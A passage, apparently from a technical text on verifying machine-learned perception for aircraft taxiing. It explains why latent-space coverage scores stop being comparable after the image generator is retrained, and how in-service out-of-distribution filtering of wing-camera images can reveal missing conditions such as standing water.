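Retraining the generator can make coverage scores hard to compare. If the airport repaints its markings and the engineer retrains G on new images, the latent axes may rotate or swap places, in which case the old regions no longer exist. If the new axes bore no relation to the old ones, a suite of 13,504 tests with full three-way coverage under the old generator would score only about 82% under the new one, roughly what random draws achieve. An assessor might suspect from this drop that testing had become worse. The engineer should keep each generator under version control, report which one produced each score, and rerun old suites with the new encoder before comparing scores.

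In-service monitoring can fill some of the gaps later. Both the EU regulation and the UN texts require manufacturers to report on vehicles after approval. An aircraft operator could similarly run the out-of-distribution filter on images from the wing camera. If the filter rejects 40 of 20,000 images and 25 of those 40 show standing water, the engineer has found a condition missing from the generator. The operating instructions can forbid taxiing in standing water until someone has retrained G and tested f on real wet runways. The filter misses some unfamiliar images, as the night-image example showed, so the operator should also have people inspect a random sample of the accepted images.
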